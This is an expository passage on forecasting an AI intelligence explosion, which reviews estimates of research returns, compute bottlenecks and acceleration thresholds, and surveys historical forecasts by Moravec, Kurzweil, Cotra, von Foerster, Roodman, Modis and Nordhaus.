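Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured progress by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, which halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. According to Forethought, the median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4. In the table above, the lower value corresponds to a thousandfold improvement in four years and the higher value to the same improvement in six months.

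Epoch AI's central estimates of r for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson give these estimates less weight because the software has less to do with frontier AI. For language models, which matter most, they could cite only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch AI, in which r was at least as high as for image recognition.

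A later study, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), argued that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise. Ho and Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The central values favour acceleration, but two of the three intervals extend below 1, so those fields are also compatible with a fizzle.

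Chan and colleagues then averaged the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. This λ is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers get about 2.6 times as much done, whereas in Jones's model duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The difference is modest, but the implausible λ suggests that the two exponents are hard to estimate separately from these data.

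Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the true r could differ from all these estimates:

- Computing power grew quickly throughout the period of the data. Some software advances, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, pay off mainly at large scale. Estimates that credit software with all of the gain will then be too high for a world in which the supply of chips stands still.
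- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use tools. Including them would raise r.
- Counting the authors of papers in a field is a crude measure of effort, and the error could go either way.
- The estimates concern the efficiency of training, but the number of artificial researchers depends on the efficiency of running them. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

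Economists have tested equations of this kind on industries that improve by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. Also, r has to fall below 1 eventually, because physics limits how much a chip can do.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as cognitive labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a case in which cognitive labour grows as the software improves, while computing power for experiments stays constant. The outcome depends on how well the extra labour can substitute for computing power.

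Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1% more expensive relative to researchers, the elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would raise its ratio of researchers to chips. At zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver for each lorry, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Above 1, the company can largely do without either input if it has enough of the other.

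The usual formula for the pace of research is (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is labour, C is computing power, both start at 1, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and C stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses ρ = −0.2 as an illustration (an elasticity of about 0.83). An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, and a millionfold increase in labour would speed it up about 24-fold.

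The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. It is about a thousandfold at 0.91 but only fourfold at 0.67, and there is no ceiling at 1 or above. Even a thirtyfold speed-up would compress a decade of software progress into four months. Chan and colleagues would count that as an intelligence explosion, because they define one as years of advances compressed into months or less. Someone who reserves the term for growth towards infinity could accept the same numbers and say that the bottleneck had prevented an explosion.

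The argument for a low elasticity is that researchers can't tell whether an idea works without trying it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. That shows how much the company values experiments, but not how badly it would do with fewer. However, the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI without a shortage of either visibly holding back progress, which is hard to reconcile with a low elasticity. Better researchers can also design more informative experiments.

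The likelihood of a software-driven explosion depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. If trials on small models show what will work on large ones, a fixed stock of chips can test more and more ideas as software becomes more efficient. But perhaps only trials close to full size are informative, in which case the historical argument for a high elasticity is weaker, because companies have never been able to run many experiments of that size. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Greater efficiency wouldn't help, because it would reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final model by the same factor, and companies would use the compute saved to make the final model bigger.

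The only attempt to estimate the elasticity from data, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in 2025, used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Epoch AI, which has argued that limited computing power would eventually stop a software-only explosion, also says it knows of no good estimate.

### How long the loop takes

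The limits in the table, such as 18 months at r = 1.2, come from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI company trains a model, uses it and later trains another. Ord's August 2026 paper examines how the mathematics changes when each cycle of the loop takes a definite time, which he calls the generation time.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite no matter how quickly the gains grow. Capability can therefore reach infinity at a finite date (a vertical asymptote) only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Ord proves that this condition and capability rising without bound are together necessary and sufficient for a vertical asymptote.

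He gives two examples to show how little the size of the gains matters. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and the gains are astronomically large, but there is no asymptote because the times ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up to infinity. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and the gains shrink as 1/n. Capability then goes to infinity in a finite time, because the times have a finite sum while the gains add up to infinity.

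Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but that would soon stop helping if the model never changed. Designing a better main training run takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, and finally level off at some ceiling. The ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence, for instance if the AI lacked training data for some skills.

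None of this makes an explosion mild. Take r = 1.2 again, with a first doubling of two months, and suppose that no doubling can take less than one month. Software reaches that floor after about nine months, when it is 64 times better than at the start. It then doubles every month, and is about 33,000 times better at 18 months, when the unmodified model reaches infinity. The difference between that and infinity matters little in practice to a forecaster, but it makes more sense to forecast how long software would take to become a hundred or a thousand times better than to forecast the date of an asymptote.

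Ord also points out that A usually stands for efficiency in these models. An explosion in efficiency produces a vast number of equally clever researchers rather than more intelligent ones. He treats the models as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled this properly.

### A threshold for present-day AI

The standard model describes what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They distinguish several ideas that are often grouped together as "recursive self-improvement". Research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI alone can speed up AI progress, without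 growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, since progress at a fully automated lab with an r of 0.7 would still slow down.

Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. the return to research, which is how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort;
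2. how much more research effort a company gets from a more capable AI;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

For the first, they use 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. This is close to r, except that effort here includes computing power as well as labour. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across past models, a 1% increase in training compute has been associated with a gain of about 0.065 ECI points, and they assume the same for a 1% gain in efficiency.

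They have almost no evidence for the second number, the amount each ECI point adds to research effort, so they work out how large it would need to be for acceleration to sustain itself. Suppose each point adds 15%. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which adds about 1% to research effort, which produces another 1% gain in efficiency. Anything above 15% per point would mean self-sustaining acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer version made its research 15% more productive than the older one did.

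They estimate how far off that threshold is by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. The two models are 16 ECI points apart. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold uplift over the same 16 points.

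Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and several of its inputs could change the answer. They think the fourfold figure, which comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, is very likely an overestimate. Staff who work four times faster also don't produce four times as much research, because research needs computing power too. These factors all lower the 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to add more than earlier ones did.

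The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for the main training of small models, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. If the true figure were tenfold and nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, which is below 9%. At 2.5-fold, one estimate for the main training of frontier models, the threshold would rise to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it can't establish which side of the threshold AI companies are now on.

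A second way to estimate the missing number gives more reason for scepticism. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend their research money efficiently, the number equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how well a more capable model replaces a larger number of copies. Estimates from 2023 put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and no company has published its share.

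The paper also describes ways in which an acceleration could be limited. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with a quick and clear test of success, such as optimising code, without getting much better at the broader range of work that has economic value. It might also speed up only part of its own development. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress would then speed up only until the parts that AI cannot improve became the bottleneck.

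In a separate financial loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. This loop could sustain an acceleration when software alone could not, but it would be slower, and estimating it requires five more elasticities.

### The extrapolation to mid-2028

All of the models for full automation start from the date when AI takes over the research. To estimate that date, Chan and colleagues cite "some tentative extrapolations", according to which AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. These are based on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Ord notes that METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work. Reaching three months of full-time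 work would take another five doublings, all beyond the range that the tasks can measure.

Even if the forecast is right, a company whose AI can finish a three-month project might still need people to choose the projects, and the equations for r apply only once AI does everything. The paper claims only that we should take full automation within the next few years seriously.

The paper concludes that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the existing evidence. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, it reports that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, which makes the idea harder to dismiss as an outsider's speculation. However, the paper takes its values of r from Ho and Whitfill and adds no new measurement. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so its agreement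 with Forethought isn't independent confirmation.

### Which numbers are measured and which are guessed

| Quantity | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year | Measured, but with little data on training compute since 2024 |
| Growth in research staff | 2 to 3 times a year at leading companies | Measured from total headcount, which includes other staff |
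| ECI points gained from more training compute | Regression across many past models | The best measured of the set |
| r | Central values mostly between 1 and 2 | Estimated from stand-ins for effort, with ranges that often include 1 |
| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | One inconclusive study | Guessed |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | Staff surveys about speed | Mostly guessed |
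| Share of research spending on running AI researchers | None published | Unknown |
| Shortest possible generation time | Large training runs can now take three months or more | Present length roughly known, minimum guessed |
| First doubling time after full automation | Current pace, adjusted for a larger workforce | Guessed |

AI companies could fill several of these gaps from their own accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the elasticity by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve, though they admit this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human labour, and cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

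## Dates derived from hardware trends and growth curves

The two oldest ways to predict when human-level AI or an intelligence explosion will arrive don't require knowing how anyone would build such a system. One is to estimate how much computing the human brain does and project when a machine will match it at a reasonable price. The other is to fit a curve to centuries of humanity's growth and extrapolate it.

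### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do similar work. He estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

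His date also depended on price, because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost less than a person, say $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Getting from 1 to 100 million MIPS takes between 26 and 27 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, his figure for the 1980s, that takes 40 years, so the hardware would arrive in 2030. He thought the doubling time had since shrunk to a year, and he expected suitable machines in the 2020s.

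The projected date depends much more on how quickly computers double in power than on how much computing the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date moves by only five years, because a tenfold increase is little more than three doublings. Changing the doubling time has a larger effect, with the same calculation giving 2017 if computers double in power every year and 2043 if they double every two years.

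Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, or one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov used his brain's computing power with an efficiency of one thirtieth when playing chess, which Moravec called plausible. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so almost any estimate for the brain would have passed the check if he had chosen a suitable fraction.

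His own forecasts had moved a long way by then, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Time of the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | What would supply them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built by a project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, with the effort that goes into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
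| Mid-1980s, for his 1988 book *Mind Children* | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

His 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still said that engineers could close the gap in ten years. He later pushed the date back, partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, but mostly because he stopped expecting anybody to pay for a giant machine. His later forecasts held up better, probably because they relied on the ordinary computer market instead of a project that nobody funded.

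Few AI researchers at the time agreed that hardware determined the pace of progress. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that the field had never properly tested whether more powerful hardware would help. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines, so their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. When the computing power available to AI programs began to grow after 1990, programs that read text and recognised speech improved too.

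In a 1998 exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose hardware was supposed to matter. Hanson saw a difficulty for the theory if the answer was the typical researcher's computer, because a funder could then speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since concentrated enormous computing power on a few models, but they have also hired more researchers.

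### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's steps

Vernor Vinge also based his 1993 forecast on hardware, but did not estimate the brain's processing power. He observed that computers had improved along a steady curve and concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from shifting with the calendar, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

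In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He expected the software to take most of another decade and to come partly from studying the brain. He therefore predicted that in 2029 an AI would be able to "do everything that any human being can do", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him.

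Kurzweil derived the later date, 2045, by comparing the computing power that money could buy with that of all human brains. If ten billion people each have a brain capable of 10^16 calculations a second, their combined capacity is 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars, his rough figure for annual spending on computing, would then buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains together, and he called that point the Singularity. The calculation includes no reason for choosing a billion as the multiple. At the growth rate he assumed, a multiple of a thousand would have put the date at about 2030.

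Kurzweil also holds that progress as a whole speeds up, which makes his claims harder to keep consistent. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes him at his word that progress doubles in fourteen years from 2000, then in seven, and so on, and objects that this quickly becomes absurd. Those intervals add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028, seventeen years before the Singularity. (Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own past predictions at 86% in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower.)

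### Biological anchors

A computer as fast as a brain still needs software. Modern AI systems get most of theirs through training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system for a day. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Moravec's home computer, which would match the brain's speed, would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many.

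Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around the cost of training in a draft report of 2020. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. She asked how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Since nobody had done it, she used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors:

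- **A human lifetime.** A brain that does 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 in its first 32 years, which are about a billion seconds.
- **Evolution.** All the nervous systems in our ancestry, from the first neurons on, did perhaps 10^41 operations.
- **The genome.** The system has about as many adjustable numbers (parameters) as the human genome has bytes, and learns from feedback that takes a long time to arrive.
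- **Neural networks.** The system does about as much computing per second as a brain, and its need for training data follows the trend of existing machine learning. Cotra made three versions of this anchor, depending on how long the system has to act before it finds out whether it did well.

That delay greatly affects how much computation training requires. Suppose a network runs at 10^16 operations a second and needs 10^15 trials. Training takes 10^31 operations if each trial lasts a second, and 3.6 × 10^34 if each lasts an hour.

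Cotra turned each anchor into a probability distribution, since any of them could be wrong by several powers of ten, and averaged them with weights. The three neural network versions got 65% of the weight between them, and the lifetime anchor got 5%. She then projected how much computing the biggest spender could afford in each future year:

affordable computing = money spent on the largest training run × operations per dollar

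Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and spending on a single training run to rise from about $1 billion in 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed to train a transformative model every two to three years. Her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by a given year was the probability that somebody could afford the necessary computation by then.

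In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. By then she thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, a lower bar than she had set before, and that training with short delays before feedback was more likely to work.

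Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate so it could judge how urgently to fund work on the risks of AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the organisation, used Cotra's work as one of the main supports for *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays arguing that this century could decide humanity's long-run future.

### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021, arguing that a machine would use computing so differently from a brain that the brain's consumption reveals almost nothing about the machine's. He pointed out that no such estimate since Moravec's had produced a reliable date. Karnofsky replied that the anchors were most useful as an upper bound. If brute-force training with known methods becomes affordable at some point this century, better ideas can only bring the date forward, so anyone who expects AI to take much longer needs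 to explain why. This is a fair defence of the claim that transformative AI is likely this century. It supports the median estimate less well, because an upper bound doesn't indicate how much earlier the true date is.

Another problem is that the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the forecast depends heavily on their weights, which Cotra set by judgement. GPT-4's training used about twenty times the computation of the raw lifetime figure without making the economy grow ten times faster. This is evidence against the simplest reading of that anchor, but only weak evidence against her forecast, since she expected machines to need more training than a child and gave the anchor little weight.

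Her assumption about algorithms looks worse. She assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years, which means it falls by a factor of about 1.3 or 1.4 a year. Cunningham and colleagues used a factor of three in the calculation described earlier. Over a decade, the slower rate cuts the requirement about 10- to 30-fold and the faster one nearly 60,000-fold. Estimates of this rate vary widely, and a gain measured on today's models may not apply to a system nobody has built. But if the true rate is close to the faster one, the same anchors give considerably earlier dates.

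### What the hardware forecasts got right

Moravec was close on the price of computing. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card from 2025, does a little over half of 10^14 ordinary arithmetic operations a second, and more at the lower precision AI programs use. An arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as one of his instructions, but this is impressive for a forecast made 27 years earlier. Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 for $1,000 by about 2020 was much too optimistic.

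Moravec was also right that cheap computing would matter, and broadly right about how. He wrote in 1998 that programs would increasingly learn their content from examples instead of people writing it by hand. Big computers "at the factory" would do the learning, and the makers would then copy the result into many smaller machines. Large language models work much like this. McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s needed only the right ideas looks far less likely today.

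None of this established when the hardware would be enough. IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005, but no humanlike mind followed, because nobody knew what software to run on it. Someone who fully accepted Moravec's number in 2005 still could not have known whether that software was five or fifty years away. Cotra's calculation estimates how much computation one way of finding the software would take, but it assumes that the method would work at the required size.

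### The population curve that reached infinity

Fitting a curve to historical data doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted a formula to these estimates in which the population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

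In ordinary exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays the same. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed instead that it rises with the number of people, because people communicate and so get better, together, at overcoming nature. If the rate is proportional to the population N, then

dN/dt = a × N²

which has the same squared term that takes Solomonoff's computer science community to infinity. They let the data choose the exact exponent and obtained

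N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Each doubling of the population uses up about half of the time left. The formula was typically within about 7% of the historical estimates, and they gave the final date a margin of five and a half years.

The table compares the formula at the middle of each year with estimates by the United Nations.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
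|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

By 2025 the formula's population figure was 16 times the real one, although for more than thirty years the real population had exceeded the formula's predictions. Umpleby's 1987 article was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a later attempt to refit the model, puts the break in the trend at around 2000.

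*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. For the formula to hold, growth had to keep rising, to 2.7% by 1990 and 6% by 2010. So the mechanism behind the fit had stopped working a quarter of a century before population totals fell behind the formula's predictions.

It stopped because women in most of the world began to have fewer children as living standards rose over the last century or so. For most of history before that, better farming had mainly allowed more people to survive. A formula with a single growth rate that depends only on population size can't account for this change. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who don't seem to have meant the date seriously, had proposed that society hold families to just over two children.

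### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman applied the method to gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Compared with population, output is probably a better measure of how much a society can invest in new ideas, and its growth has slowed less.

He also had an economic reason to expect a curve of this shape. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so over the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. This triples the inputs and raises output ninefold, to 36. Standard models of economic growth don't show this acceleration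 because technology is assumed to improve at a fixed rate, regardless of what society spends on it.

Roodman then added randomness to the model, since plagues, wars and inventions keep history from following a smooth path. This made infinite output nearly certain, though he had hoped it would make it merely possible. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that it never would was 1 in 10^69. Roodman notes that the range accounts for random events and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

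Roodman's growth model gives a median explosion date of 1527 when it starts from 10,000 BCE. In individual simulations, growth takes off as early as 3000 BCE or still hasn't by 5000 CE. When Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its projections with what happened next, growth was much faster than projected in the nineteenth century and slower than projected after 1990. On his curve towards 2047, world output rises from $73.6 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 dollars. That would take average growth of about 11% a year, and the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

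Roodman took the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could spike or collapse, not as a forecast. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), includes a version in which growth uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* objects more bluntly that if more people mean more ideas and faster growth, a world with four times the population of 1880 should be growing about four times as fast, and it isn't. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for this that keeps part of the theory. Growth accelerated for 10,000 years because extra output supported more people, who produced more ideas. Falling birth rates broke that link, and growth in the richest countries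 has been steady for 150 years. AI that can replace human labour would restore the link, because an economy can use its extra output to build more machines.

This makes an explosion plausible without Roodman's curve, but it also removes most of the reason to believe the curve's date. If the old pattern resumes only when AI can replace people, the timing depends on when AI can do that, which cannot be inferred from world output since 10,000 BCE.

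### Modis: milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's case for accelerating change rests partly on lists of major events, from the origin of life to the computer, that come closer and closer together. The physicist Theodore Modis supplied much of that evidence and became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) recalls that he compiled 28 milestones from thirteen sources, and that Kurzweil's 2005 book charted the data behind them in four ways.

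To turn a list of events into numbers, Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap before the next milestone meant faster change. The acceleration therefore comes entirely from how closely the compilers spaced their events. People who know more about the twentieth century than about the Stone Age will tend to list more events from the twentieth century, and their list will show acceleration towards the present whether or not change actually sped up.

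Modis thinks the acceleration was real but temporary. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, whose simplest form is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left, as with a rumour that spreads fastest when half the town has heard it. Early on, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. By Modis's reckoning the two differ by 15% when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, which leaves about a sevenfold increase to come. He believes that a trend begins to have a serious impact on society at about this stage, so the trends Kurzweil relies on should have roughly a factor of ten left in them and no explosion.

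In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that an exponential fitted to his milestone data predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The S-curve put the next one at about 2033. This counts against the exponential, but which events rank among the great milestones of cosmic history is subjective, and someone else might have counted deep learning as a milestone of the 2010s.

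Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, responds that periods of slow growth separate the curves. He adds in the 2012 chapter that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve with its own ceiling.

He is surely right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever, but forecasters can't tell from the data where the ceiling is until growth has begun to slow. His own estimates were too low. He thought internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72% of the population, and it later passed 90%. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise by less than a factor of eight before growth stopped. The Intel chip he cited as the next in the series had about 3 billion, and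 a laptop processor that Apple released in 2023 had 92 billion. A forecaster who relied on his estimate of when computing would level off would have badly underestimated the computing power available to AI developers.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like if a singularity were approaching. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In his model, computers and software become more productive every year while the supply of labour hardly grows. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that determines whether scarce chips would hold back automated researchers. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows, but if it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production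 and growth accelerates. In this model, growth takes off after about 70 years if the elasticity is 1.25 and computers improve by 10% a year.

He drew six tests from this and applied them to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Result | Time to singularity at the current trend |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Negative | – |
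| Capital takes a rising share of income | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Faulty statistics are hiding a productivity boom | Negative | – |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year. In his model, the acceleration in growth becomes obvious when that share passes 80%, which at this rate would happen in about 2100.

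Nordhaus tested whether mismeasurement could be hiding an economic transformation by computers. Technologists often claim that the statistics miss the benefits of free software and better phones, and he agreed that they miss some. But if computers were transforming the economy, the industries that use them should show a surge in productivity, and he found no broad surge.

In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants disagreed about how much weight to give these results against Roodman's curve. One took them as real evidence against an early date and said that, from economic arguments of this kind alone, he would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%. He also thought Roodman's model put the date at least 20 to 40 years too early, because it ignores the tendency of slow periods to persist. But he did not trust Nordhaus's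 method any more than Roodman's, because it used fairly little short-term data and made stronger assumptions about what technological change would look like.

Those assumptions limit what the tests can detect. As *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Computers get cheaper at a constant pace and slowly displace labour, so warning signs would appear in the national accounts decades ahead. In Good's version the pace of innovation changes, and in Forethought's software explosion this happens first inside a few companies, whose research is a tiny part of the economy. Nordhaus's tests could stay negative until such an explosion was well under way.

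## Early organisations that planned around a date

In the 1990s a few readers of Vinge and Moravec decided to try to build a general AI themselves rather than wait for advances in hardware to produce one. They set up small organisations, usually with a target year, and some left their plans and arguments online. The target years passed without a general AI, but the records are still useful because they show how the founders chose their dates. In the best-documented case, the date had little to do with how long the work would take.

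### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity", in November 1996. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes its opening, which uses Solomonoff's four-year series of ever-faster doublings. Yudkowsky projected that the series would start in 2021, when computers would match the brain's processing power. He added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

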